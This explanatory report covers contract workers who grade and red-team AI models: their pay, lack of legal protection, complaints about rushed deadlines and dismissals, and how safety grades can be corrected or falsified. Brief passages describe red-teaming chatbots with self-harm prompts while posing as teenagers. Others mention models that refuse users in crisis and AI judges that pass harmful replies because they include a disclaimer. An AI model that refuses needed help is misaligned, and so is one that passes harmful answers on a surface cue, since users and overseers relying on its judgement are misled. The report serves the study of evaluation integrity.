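# Whistleblowing by contract workers who evaluate AI models: reported pressure on safety results and the protections available

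## Who evaluates AI models under contract, and what does whistleblowing mean for them?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, rely on people to test those models before and after release. Testers ask a model questions and record whether its answers are accurate, useful or dangerous. Many of them are contract evaluators, meaning they test or grade a model without being employed by its developer. They include people working from home for $15 an hour, biologists who probe a single model, and the staff of small research organisations that publish under their own name.

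*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, puts the number of workers who train and test the big models at "likely tens of thousands" and notes that public data do not allow an exact count.

Contract evaluators' judgements matter because developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, and cite them when they tell the public about its risks. If somebody applies pressure to change those results, a contract evaluator may be among the first to notice, but pay, secrecy agreements and legal status often make it hard for that person to report it.

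### From request to published report

When a new chatbot answers a user who hints at self-harm, someone must record whether the answer was safe. That record is a safety grade, and it may also state how severe the failure was. Firms differ in how a grade gets from the worker to the developer, but OpenAI has described the developer's part of the process in some detail and vendor workers have described theirs, which is enough for a composite account.

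Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that the company's internal teams generally make the first decisions about which risks to test. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its failures.) OpenAI also chooses the testers, the version of the model they get and their instructions. The choice of version can largely determine the grade, since a version without its safety measures may comply with requests that the finished product refuses.

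A developer that needs many outputs graded often hires a vendor to recruit, pay and supervise raters. Raters are contract evaluators who score outputs against written guidelines, which define what counts as unsafe. Changing the guidelines can therefore change many grades at once. Android Authority reported that Google gives some of the work on its Gemini models to the vendor GlobalLogic. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, until late 2024 Google encouraged raters to skip specialised material they lacked the expertise to judge, and then began encouraging them to rate whatever parts they understood. That change concerned expertise rather than safety, but a new definition of "unsafe" would affect grades throughout a project in the same way.

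Then the rater reads the exchange and picks a label, usually under time pressure. In the union survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of those said the time was often too short for accurate work. Vendors can also score raters using gold questions, which are test items with preset answers mixed in with regular tasks. A worker at the vendor Telus described weekly quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker reported a required accuracy rate of 97%. Raters who disagree with a preset answer lose points even when they are right, so the scoring pushes them to give the answers the vendor expects.

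A reviewer may then check the contractor's work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) obtained an internal document written for contractors who check other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. On projects with adjudication, a second review settles or replaces the earlier grade. There are good reasons to check grades. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. But reviews can also be unreliable. A former worker on the rating platform Outlier told the union researchers that a reviewer with no background in business had marked down their work in that field, and that managers discouraged appeals because appeals took too much labour.

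A developer may permit an answer that a tester marked as high-risk. According to Ahmad and colleagues, staff must decide after a red-teaming campaign whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the example breaks it. If no policy fits, they decide whether to write one or to revise the behaviour they want from the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. Some findings are also turned into automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI took testers' prompts as seeds, used GPT-4 to produce similar ones, and had a GPT-4 classifier check whether the system refused or rewrote the bad ones. The people who choose the seeds or set the classifier's rules therefore also influence the result.

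The launch decision comes last. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists model developers, product teams and risk reviewers among the people who review test results. The results go into scorecards, and a model that scores "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release. OpenAI typically publishes a summary of the results in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI writes the card, so its staff choose which findings appear and how they are worded.

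### Raters, freelance specialists and outside organisations

Raters do the bulk grading and see the least of how it is used. Respondents to the union survey named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. The organisers found their 160 respondents through social media and worker networks, so the percentages may not represent the trade as a whole. The vendor or one of its subcontractors pays the rater and provides a team lead to supervise. Median pay was $15 an hour, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported rates above $50 on some assignments connected with OpenAI.

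Some raters do not know whose model they are grading. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* was written by someone who had done such work for several firms, including trying to make a model break its own rules on offensive content, and never learned which company's product it was.

Raters are easy to remove. The industry calls it offboarding, which means ending a worker's access to a project, often without a formal dismissal. In the union survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker logged in to find a notice about "community guidelines", wrote to support, and got what looked like a template reply. The worker waited three months until a friendly manager restored the account, and concluded that an automated flag had caused the suspension.

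Developers bring in freelance specialists and red teamers for their knowledge of subjects such as virology, law, a regional language or how to break software. OpenAI used more than 100 external red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, to test GPT-4o. The developer may pay them directly, or they may work through what *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) calls boutique safety and data services. Some red teamers are volunteers. They are supervised less closely than raters. The developer's staff write the brief, which may simply tell them to "explore" or may list specific threats to try.

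Specialists usually know which company's model they are testing, and they can read the system card afterwards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tried their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and scored how much the models could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Their scores went into the overall assessment and the system cards. An expert on such a panel knows their own scores but does not automatically see the other experts' scores or how much weight the company gave to any of them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) observes that external teams often lack the power to make the fixes they would recommend. To remove a specialist, the developer need do little more than let the engagement end and not invite them back.

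Third-party evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models and report under their own name. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are most often in the news. Most are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. These organisations employ, pay and supervise their own staff, but the developer's money may still fund the salaries. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free model use. It says that some decline the offer and that no payment depends on the results.

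These evaluators see much more than the other two groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in November 2026, promising access, depending on the assessment, to source code, training data, monitoring systems and its own researchers. A developer cannot sack an evaluator's employee, but it can keep that person off an assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and can choose which staff they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.) An organisation that hopes to test a developer's next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

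### The same task with different rights

People who grade the same chatbot answer can work under three different legal arrangements. Some are employees of the vendor. Others are agency workers, formally employed by a staffing firm that supplies the vendor. Others are independent contractors, who are self-employed and fall outside many of the laws that protect employees.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that GlobalLogic employs some raters itself while at least seven subcontractors employ others, often as temps without paid holidays or as contractors without even sick pay. Across all vendors, 81% of respondents in the study's breakdown were employees for US tax purposes ("W-2" workers), more than half of them part-time. The other 19% were independent contractors ("1099" workers), though the study gives 23% elsewhere. AWU-CWA and TechEquity note that 1099 workers in the United States have no right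 to a minimum wage, overtime or workers' compensation, and that discrimination and disability law doesn't protect them.

Employment status matters when a rater speaks up because protection under many laws depends first on whether the person is an employee, and of which firm. Suppose a rater employed by a staffing agency complains about an instruction from the developer. The developer asks the vendor to take the rater off the project, the vendor tells the agency it no longer needs them, and the agency has no other work to offer. The rater has lost the job, yet the agency, their only legal employer, gave no improper instruction and may never have heard of the complaint. An independent contractor is in a still weaker position, because a company that stops sending them tasks can describe this as an ordinary business choice. Courts and government agencies can look beyond the contract's label to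 how the work is actually done, but a rater would have to establish employee status before arguing the safety complaint.

### What the legal terms mean

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or serious danger, known from the inside through one's work, to someone who could act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or, more riskily, a journalist. A rater who tells a team lead that a batch of grades looks falsified may already be blowing the whistle in the everyday sense, even without thinking of it that way.

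The law protects only some whistleblowing. A report is a protected disclosure, meaning that the law shields the person who made it from punishment, only if its content, its recipient and the person making it all qualify. A worker might be protected for sending a transcript to a regulator but not for sending the same transcript to a newspaper. A sincere worry that a model is unsafe may not qualify if the law in question covers only breaches of law, or only certain kinds of danger.

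Retaliation is punishment for a report or a refusal, such as dismissal, removal from a project or loss of work. Among raters, it is hard to distinguish from ordinary interruptions in work. Two-thirds of the union's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and some workers said they were never told why they had been suspended. If a rater stops receiving tasks two days after a complaint, the timing is suspicious, but the vendor has a ready explanation that is quite possibly true.

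Refusal protection covers someone who declines an unlawful instruction, whether or not they have reported it. This may be the more natural case for a rater, who might refuse a lead's instruction to change a grade without reporting it to a regulator. A law that protects reports does not necessarily protect that refusal.

Contract evaluators may also be bound by secrecy agreements. In the sample terms that OpenAI has published for organisations that test its models before release, confidential information includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the law usually allows a whistleblower's report rather than requiring it, so that exception would often not help. Some whistleblower laws override such clauses, though a worker would not learn this from the contract alone. The union study describes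 non-disclosure agreements as widespread among raters too.

### Why a rater's evidence rarely reaches the published result

Suppose a project produces 100,000 grades, and the developer reports that 1% of answers were unsafe. One rater graded 500 of them, marked 50 as unsafe, and later found that someone had changed all 50 to "safe" for no good reason. The rater can't tell from their own screen whether this happened to anyone else. If it happened only to them, the true figure is 1.05%, and the published one is close to right despite the misconduct. If it happened to all 200 raters on the project, the true figure is 11%.

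Even a large gap between what a rater saw and what a developer published can have an innocent cause. The rater may have graded an early version, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that an updated system may no longer have the risks found earlier. The developer may have changed its policy in between, or drawn the published figure from an automated test that the rater never saw. Public reports seldom contain enough data to rule out these explanations. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* suggests that evaluators may have a legitimate reason for leaving data out, since they do not want to give attackers ideas, but the omissions still make it hard for outsiders to check a figure.

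Records are also a problem because they sit on the vendor's or developer's platform. Workers lose access when they are offboarded, and copying the records beforehand may breach the secrecy agreement. A rater can more often document the instruction, including who sent it, when, which grades it covered, and what the guidelines said that day. This can be good evidence of pressure on a grade, but showing that the pressure affected the published figure would require the developer's own files.

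## What have contract workers reported about pressure on safety results?

Contract workers who have spoken publicly about their work for Google, OpenAI and Meta mostly complain of problems such as deadlines too short to check an answer, medical questions they are not qualified to judge, or colleagues who let a chatbot do the work. These problems can make a safety result wrong even if nobody means to falsify it. No confirmed case has emerged of a supervisor ordering a rater to change a recorded safety grade. A few of the workers lost their jobs or projects after complaining.

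The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such orders are rare. An allegation may be in a court file or a regulator's correspondence that no newspaper has covered. A dishonest manager also has little need to involve the rater, because on a project with adjudication, a reviewer can replace the rater's grade and the rater may never find out. Only the reviewers and managers who see both grades could report the change, and because there are fewer of them than raters, a company could more easily work out who had talked.

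### Deadlines too short to check the answer

The best-documented complaint is about time pressure. In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg on the people who graded Google's chatbot, then called Bard. They worked for vendors including Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour. Six of them said their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown as Google competed with OpenAI, and that they had to assess answers about medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. Bloomberg also saw internal documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. One example in the instructions was about the evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

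Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker who had worked as a Google rater for ten years, said in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* (2023) that raters often got two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify. If they ran over, an automated system could lock their account, and they would have no paid work until someone dealt with it days or weeks later. They could hand back tasks that allowed too little time, but handing back too many could also get them locked out.

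A rater in that position can guess, exceed the time limit or return the task, and only guessing carries no risk of a lockout. The deadline therefore puts pressure on the grade even though nobody has told the rater what grade to give. Raters probably miss more of the failures that take longer to find. They can spot a slur in seconds, but they need to do a search to catch a wrong dose in a fluent, confident answer, and without time for that they will tend to let it through. Suppose 50 answers out of 1,000 contain a dangerous error of that kind. If honest but hurried raters catch 15 of them, the recorded failure rate is 1.5% instead of 5%.

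Google disputed part of this, telling Bloomberg that AI did not automatically flag workers for exceeding time targets and that Appen was responsible for all performance reviews. Appen did not respond, and Accenture said it does not comment on client work. Documents support the claim about short deadlines, but the claim about automated lockouts is based on what Stackhouse and other workers have said.

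Two years later, a rater at a different vendor, GlobalLogic, made a similar complaint. GlobalLogic had contracted thousands of US raters to work on Google's AI at $16 to $21 an hour. According to Futurism's summary of a 2025 Guardian investigation, the rater said she was under pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone who had just been diagnosed sitting in a car and searching for the text she was editing. She complained about speed and did not describe being told to give a particular grade.

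Google gave much the same answer both times. In 2023 it said that ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were only one of its ways of promoting accuracy. In 2025 it said that raters' outside feedback helps it measure how well its systems work but doesn't directly affect its algorithms or models. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that tired raters are teaching the chatbot to be wrong, but a poor one to concerns about safety results. Those results are measurements, so if raters help Google measure its systems, rushed ratings make the results less reliable.

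The raters cannot show that their hurried grades ended up in any figure Google published. Those who spoke to Alba did not know where their feedback went. Google may have discarded the worst of it, averaged it with other people's, or used it only to compare two drafts of an answer for tone.

### What the survey of 160 workers adds

A survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity gives some idea of how common these complaints are beyond the workers who talk to journalists. It covered 160 data workers in the United States, and the researchers also held 15 in-depth interviews. Of the survey respondents, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they had not been adequately trained, which is about 139 people if everyone answered the question. That many complaints are unlikely to be the result of one bad team lead.

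The 87% figure can't be generalized to all American raters, because recruiting through social media and worker networks tends to reach people who have a grievance or know someone who does. Raters who are content, who work a few hours a week and never look at a forum, or who are too frightened to answer are probably under-represented. The survey also did not cover raters in other countries, such as Kenya or the Philippines.

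"Inadequate training" was the respondents' own judgement, and how prepared raters feel does not show how accurately they grade. Measuring their accuracy would require comparing a sample of their grades with those of specialists who had enough time. The study's claim that poor conditions lead to "higher-risk AI systems" is plausible, but its evidence is much stronger on the conditions than on the systems. The union also has an interest in the claim, since it wants to organise these workers.

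The survey is more useful for explaining why a threatened lockout would work. Respondents had a median of 29 paid hours a week, which at the median wage comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker in that position has a strong reason to meet the deadline, even if that means submitting a grade they doubt.

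The study's four headline findings cover pay, control over the work, health benefits and the risks workers see in AI. None of them measures how often workers are told to change a grade, so the survey doesn't show whether such instructions are common or rare.

### Guidelines that let errors through

Raters can also pass a faulty answer while following the rules. Under the guidelines Alba describes, raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search. They did not need to check facts rigorously when judging whether an answer was helpful. In one worked example, the question was who Michael Jackson was, and the model's answer dated his film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The error counted as minor because it mattered little to the question.

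A company may reasonably want separate scores for helpfulness and accuracy, which are different qualities. Google said that some workers who were worried about accuracy may have been assessing tone, presentation or other attributes. Under the guidelines, raters also had to make sure that answers did not contain inaccurate or misleading information. Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, was still troubled that the chatbot got basic facts wrong, and thought tolerating such errors would help these tools look accurate when they were not.

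The *Moonwalker* rule would be dangerous if applied to drug doses, though it is harmless for film dates. It is unclear whether raters applied it to doses. A rater given three minutes and told not to check too rigorously might well do so, but that is a guess, and nobody has published the grades that would test it.

The documents also don't show that Google relaxed a rule to improve a result. To show that, a worker would need the guidelines from before and after the change, the date it took effect, and the scores before and after, preferably with some record of why the company made it. Workers came closer to this with a change at GlobalLogic that encouraged raters to judge the parts of specialist material they understood, because they could describe both the old rule and the new one. A rater who knew nothing about oncology could previously skip an answer on chemotherapy, but under the new rule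 might approve its spelling and structure while missing a lethal dose. Google might have had an innocent reason for the change, such as wanting feedback on how readable technical answers are to ordinary people.

### Ed Stackhouse and the Appen dismissals

Stackhouse took his complaint about deadlines to the US Senate in a letter dated 15 May 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of a hearing held the next day, lists the letter. According to Alba, he warned that the speed at which raters had to review content could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He did not accuse anybody of altering results.

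Appen then dismissed him and five other raters. The Alphabet Workers Union (the AWU-CWA of the survey) gives the date as 31 May, 16 days after the date of the letter, in *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023), but Alba puts the notices in June. The union also says the six received a copy of an unsigned non-disclosure agreement minutes before they lost their jobs.

Appen gave "business conditions" as its reason for the dismissals. The raters found this hard to believe because they had just received several emails offering bonuses for working longer hours on AI products. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023), Michelle Curtis, another of the six, said Appen was desperate to hire at the time. A company can cut some posts while expanding others, but Appen would then need to explain why it picked these six.

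On 14 June the union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that handles complaints that employers punished workers for organising. The NLRB's record, *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023), lists allegations of unlawful discharge and coercive statements. Nine days after the filing, Appen's human resources department told the six workers that they would get their jobs back, with back pay.

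Alba and NBC Philadelphia both reported that Stackhouse was reinstated. That September, he confirmed that he had his job back with back pay. He also said the threat of termination was "always there".

The motive is less certain. The union brought the charge against Appen, although NBC Philadelphia describes the charges as coming "from" the NLRB, and a charge is only an allegation. The NLRB's record lists the case as open and shows no decision, though the agency warns that its list of documents is incomplete. Appen may have reinstated the workers because it expected to lose, or because it preferred re-employing six unhappy raters to fighting them in public. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg's questions about organising. Google said the matter was between the workers and Appen, and that it respected the right of Appen's employees to join a union.

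The charge alleged retaliation for organising, not for a safety warning, and the six had a union to file it for them, so this was not a win for a lone whistleblower. Curtis thought she would not have got her job back had she acted alone.

In January 2024, Google told Appen that it would end all its contracts with the company from 19 March, so anyone who had returned to Google work through Appen had about nine months of it at most. The Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) estimated that the decision would affect at least 2,000 workers in the United States and Canada.

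No public evidence connects the cancellation with the complaints. Google made the decision after what NBC Philadelphia calls a "strategic review process", and Appen said it had no warning. Appen's revenue had fallen 13% in 2022 and 30% in 2023, and former employees had complained of weak quality controls, so Google could have had ordinary commercial reasons to leave. But the episode shows that a rater who wins a job back from a vendor can keep it only as long as the developer pays for the work.

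### Other workers who lost work after complaining

Ricardo Levario, a former teacher, rated Google's products for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that some raters there had aligned with the Alphabet Workers Union by early 2024, and that their numbers grew after a survey exposed concerns about pay and conditions. Workers allege that GlobalLogic responded by banning internal social channels, which remote staff had relied on to talk to one another. Levario kept using them, and the company dismissed him. He says this happened days after he filed a whistleblower complaint.

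The Nation (2025) dates the dismissal to February 2025 and describes Levario as one of the most prominent organisers in a union campaign. The complaint, the campaign and the breach of the ban are all possible reasons for the dismissal, and they may overlap. If GlobalLogic banned the channels to stop workers organising, as workers allege, then firing him for breaking the ban is not very different from firing him for the campaign.

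Levario says he made a whistleblower complaint, but the reported conflict was about pay, conditions and organising, so his case is not evidence that anyone tampered with safety grades. According to HR Grapevine, two other workers complained to the NLRB that they had lost their jobs for discussing wages and advocating for colleagues, which are also labour rights issues.

Google said that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those firms were responsible for their working conditions. It had said the same about Appen. But Fortune (2025) reports that the NLRB had ruled that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had enough control over other groups of contract staff to count legally as their employer. Alphabet was contesting this in federal court.

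Accenture's writers on Bard had been producing creative answers for the chatbot, such as a poem about dragons in the style of Shakespeare, when Accenture briefly reassigned them to review obscene and graphic prompts. People familiar with the matter told Alba that one worker complained to human resources, and the project then abruptly ended for the US team. Some of their counterparts in Manila continued to work on Bard.

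Accenture did not comment, so its explanation for stopping the work is not available. It may have done so to protect its staff, which would be to its credit. But if the Manila writers were still getting the same prompts, Accenture had moved the problem to people who were less likely to complain. Alba does not report what the Manila writers were doing. The American writers saw a colleague object and the project disappear, and could easily have concluded that complaining could end everyone's work, whether or not Accenture intended that lesson.

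### Meta's Cannes project and objections to the test itself

Contract evaluators may also object to what a company asks them to test. Covalen, a contractor for Meta, ran a project called Cannes in which hundreds of people posed as teenagers and questioned chatbots made by Meta's competitors, without those companies' knowledge. WIRED first reported the project in June 2026. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the workers created accounts with false ages under 18, sent prompts and images to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, and logged the replies in spreadsheets.

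In one round of the project, which ended in August 2025, the contractors sent more than 45,000 prompts, and the project was still running in April 2026. Constantin says WIRED reviewed a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more about eating disorders, and at least 239 about sex or romance. Many of the messages were written as if by children in crisis, including a pregnant 13-year-old looking for pills.

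The testing upset some of the workers who did it. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* quotes a former worker who had seen "a lot of things I wish I hadn't". That complaint was about distressing material, and the wider criticism was about the secrecy and scale of the testing. The reported objections do not include a claim that Covalen or Meta altered the results.

Meta called the project responsible, industry-standard safety testing. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, looked at sample prompts and a summary of the work. She said a months-long effort on this scale, with dummy accounts posing as children, was outside what the industry usually considers standard.

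There is a good case for testing what chatbots tell distressed teenagers, because distressed teenagers use them. There is also a case for not warning the companies, which might otherwise improve their chatbots' answers just for the test. Asking low-level contract staff to spend months on such material is harder to defend if they had little support, but the quoted worker's remark alone does not establish what support Covalen gave.

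It is also unclear how Meta used the rival chatbots' answers. The Decoder notes that the documents WIRED reviewed do not show this. An internal Covalen document described the work as safety benchmarking that produced datasets "for model comparison and compliance", and Meta denied using the answers to train its own models. The document is consistent with that denial, but a dataset collected for comparison can later be used for other purposes.

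The contractors' reports on Cannes describe a company collecting many safety failures, probably eagerly, because they were its competitors' failures. Cannes is relevant here mainly because a headline about contractors, secret tests and suicidal teenagers could lead readers to mistake it for a safety cover-up.

### Workers who grade carelessly or falsely

Raters sometimes cause wrong grades themselves. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and found that vendors had fired several people for using AI to do work that was supposed to supply human judgement. One contractor said firings happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

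Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models. Mercor confirmed that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and said it immediately removes anyone found to have done so. The worker's admission, the letter and the company's statement leave little doubt that such cheating happens, but it is unclear how often. The projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document, and "tons" could mean 1% of them or 10%.

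The fourth contractor Cox interviewed, who chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, had worked for various AI companies, so the sabotage cannot be tied to an OpenAI project. The contractor felt guilty about the work and wanted to disrupt the models' training, but doubted that the sabotage made much difference because hundreds of others were also rating prompts.

They may be right where several people rate the same answer and the majority decides. Where each answer gets only one grade, false grades do more damage, and whether they raise or lower the recorded rate of unsafe answers depends on how the rater cheats. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, 99% of raters grade perfectly, and the remaining 1% flip a coin. The coin-flippers mark half of their answers unsafe, so the recorded rate rises to about 1.5%. If they instead mark everything safe to get through the queue,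 the rate falls only to 0.99%. When failures are rare, a few raters who grade at random can therefore distort the result more than a few who mark everything safe.

This gives vendors a legitimate reason to check grades, overrule some of them and remove people from projects, but a vendor acting in bad faith could also use it as an excuse. The document that Cox obtained told reviewers not to explain to workers why they suspected AI use, because the workers would then know what to hide. That is a sensible way to catch cheats, but workers who have done nothing wrong cannot easily answer an accusation without knowing what it is based on.

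The document told reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not to rely on AI-detection software, which it called unreliable. One sign they looked for was finishing very quickly. On a project with deadlines like those at Appen, a rater who had been penalized for working slowly could then be suspected of using AI for speeding up. Cox does not report any vendor using an accusation of AI use to get rid of a worker who had raised a safety concern.

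### What anonymous accounts can show about frequency

An anonymous account can show that something happened, especially if the reporter has seen documents. Bloomberg's copy of the instructions is good evidence of three-minute deadlines, whether or not the workers who described them were typical. Anonymous accounts are much less useful for showing how often something happens, because nobody knows how the people who spoke compare with those who didn't.

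Requests for workers' accounts can make problems look more common than they are, because people with bad experiences are more likely to respond. Cox's article asks prompt reviewers at AI companies to get in touch, and the web page for the union study invites data workers to send in their stories. But the contractors who spoke to Alba withheld their names because they might lose their jobs, and those who spoke to Cox did not have permission to talk to the press. Others in the same position presumably kept quiet out of fear, which makes the problems look less common. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

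Repetition can also make a small amount of evidence look bigger. Stackhouse appears in the Senate record, Bloomberg's report, union press releases and his own statement, but he is one witness. Constantin, eWeek and The Decoder all draw on WIRED's reporting about Cannes. Senator Markey's office (2023) wrote to AI companies that workers who are expected to screen out dangerous chatbot answers may have little time to assess them. The letter shows that the concern had reached Congress, but its footnotes cite published work, so it does not add another worker's testimony.

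Anonymity also makes it harder for companies to respond. If a worker's name, project and dates are secret, Google cannot check what happened on that project, and a general statement about rigorous testing may be the best it can offer. The Appen dispute was easier to check because workers gave their names and the union filed a charge that the agency put on record. But being named also put workers at risk. Stackhouse lost his job about two weeks after signing a letter to the Senate.

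Even a proper survey might miss orders to change grades if they were uncommon. Suppose researchers asked 160 randomly chosen raters whether a supervisor had ever told them to falsify a safety grade, and all 160 truthfully said no. The true share of raters who had been told to do so could still be as high as about 1.9%, or some 370 people in a workforce of 20,000. At that share, a sample of 160 would have a 5% chance of including none of them.

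## When is changing a safety grade a correction, and when is it falsification?

Changing a safety grade is a correction if someone has compared the model's response with the guidelines and found the first grade wrong. It is falsification if the person behind the change wants a different result and either knows the first grade was right or hasn't checked. In both cases the grade changes from "unsafe" to "safe", so a rater who notices the change may be unable to tell which has happened.

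Some cases fall between correction and falsification. A manager may sincerely believe that the raters are too strict, and send only their "unsafe" grades for a second look. Nobody lies about any single response, but the final figure can be wrong enough that a model passes when it should have failed.

### Honest reasons to revise a grade

*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, has a written procedure for settling disagreements between raters. In the first two stages, two people label each item and discuss any disagreement, and a senior researcher decides if they still cannot agree. In the third stage, three workers vote, and the senior researcher decides only if all three give different labels, which happened with 152 of 3,600 items. Disagreement triggers the review, whether or not anyone dislikes the result.

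Some test items are faulty and should be removed. *SafeTutors* reports that 57 of its 1,500 items had inconsistent labels from different stages. It removed 21 because the question did not test the risk it was written for, and kept the other 36 with a note that they were ambiguous between categories. These reasons concern the questions themselves and would hold whatever a model had answered. A developer that looks for faults only in the questions its model failed will raise its model's score even if every fault it finds is real.

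Raters also misunderstand their instructions. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each graded. For each rater, they fitted a small set of rules that predicted which conversations the rater would call unsafe, then compared those rules with a set fitted to safety experts' answers. Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot responded safely. Changing those grades is clearly a correction, because the rule already existed and the raters applied it to the wrong text.

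Other disagreements were harder to settle. Some raters marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and some objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had marked such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues think the raters had a point, because the policy did not say whether changing the subject was acceptable. Overruling these raters means choosing a rule, and the honest way to do that is to write the rule down and regrade every response it affects, including those that already passed.

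A developer may also find that its old rule measured the wrong thing. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for building safety evaluations, which Business Standard describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. One is to stop treating refusal as proof of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on a test that counts refusals, but Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company as writing that declining to engage with a user in crisis "is, itself, a failure". A project that adopted this view would have to change some old "safe" grades to "unsafe", and probably some "unsafe" grades to "safe".

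New grading rules can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. Anthropic recommends grading whole conversations and failing the model if it responds inappropriately at any point. Suppose a model gives a bad reply 1% of the time, independently at each turn. It fails 1% of the time when graded reply by reply, but about 4.9% of the time when graded over five-reply conversations. The second figure may be more useful, but comparing it with last year's reply-by-reply score of 1% would be a mistake. For controlled comparisons between systems, OpenAI similarly advises keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and disclosing the scoring method and its known limitations.

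### Choosing who adjudicates

A second opinion can be biased by the choice of who gives it, because experts may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages. They had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute training session, but the reliability of their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, where anything under 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention disorders.

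The psychiatrists disagreed consistently about whether the AI made its own limits clear, a factor scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, explaining in an interview that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A second psychiatrist thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy, and gave only scores of 3, 4 and 5. If a developer had set the pass mark at 3, at least 92% of the responses would have failed with the first psychiatrist as adjudicator, and none with the second.

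Agreement was worst on this factor, and three people are a small sample. But both psychiatrists were honest and could defend their standard, so a manager who knew their habits could get almost any result by choosing whom to ask, without anyone having to change a grade they believed in. The obvious protection is to name the adjudicator before the results come in.

Jafari and colleagues would go further and preserve the disagreement, because an average of the three psychiatrists' scores may not match any clinician's judgement. That is a good reason to publish the spread of grades alongside the final figure, but the developer must still decide whether to launch the model.

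The adjudicator can also be another AI model. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that AI judges sometimes pass a harmful response just because it includes a disclaimer. If a project sent its "unsafe" grades to such a judge, the judge would overturn some correct ones, always in favour of the model being tested. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. Its separate document for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, also asks them to report how well the AI and human grades agree and to consider using a judge model that is not one of those being tested.

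### How gold questions can change grades without an order

Gold questions are a good way to catch raters who click at random, provided the preset answers are clearly right. Where the guidelines are unclear, gold questions can change how honest raters grade.

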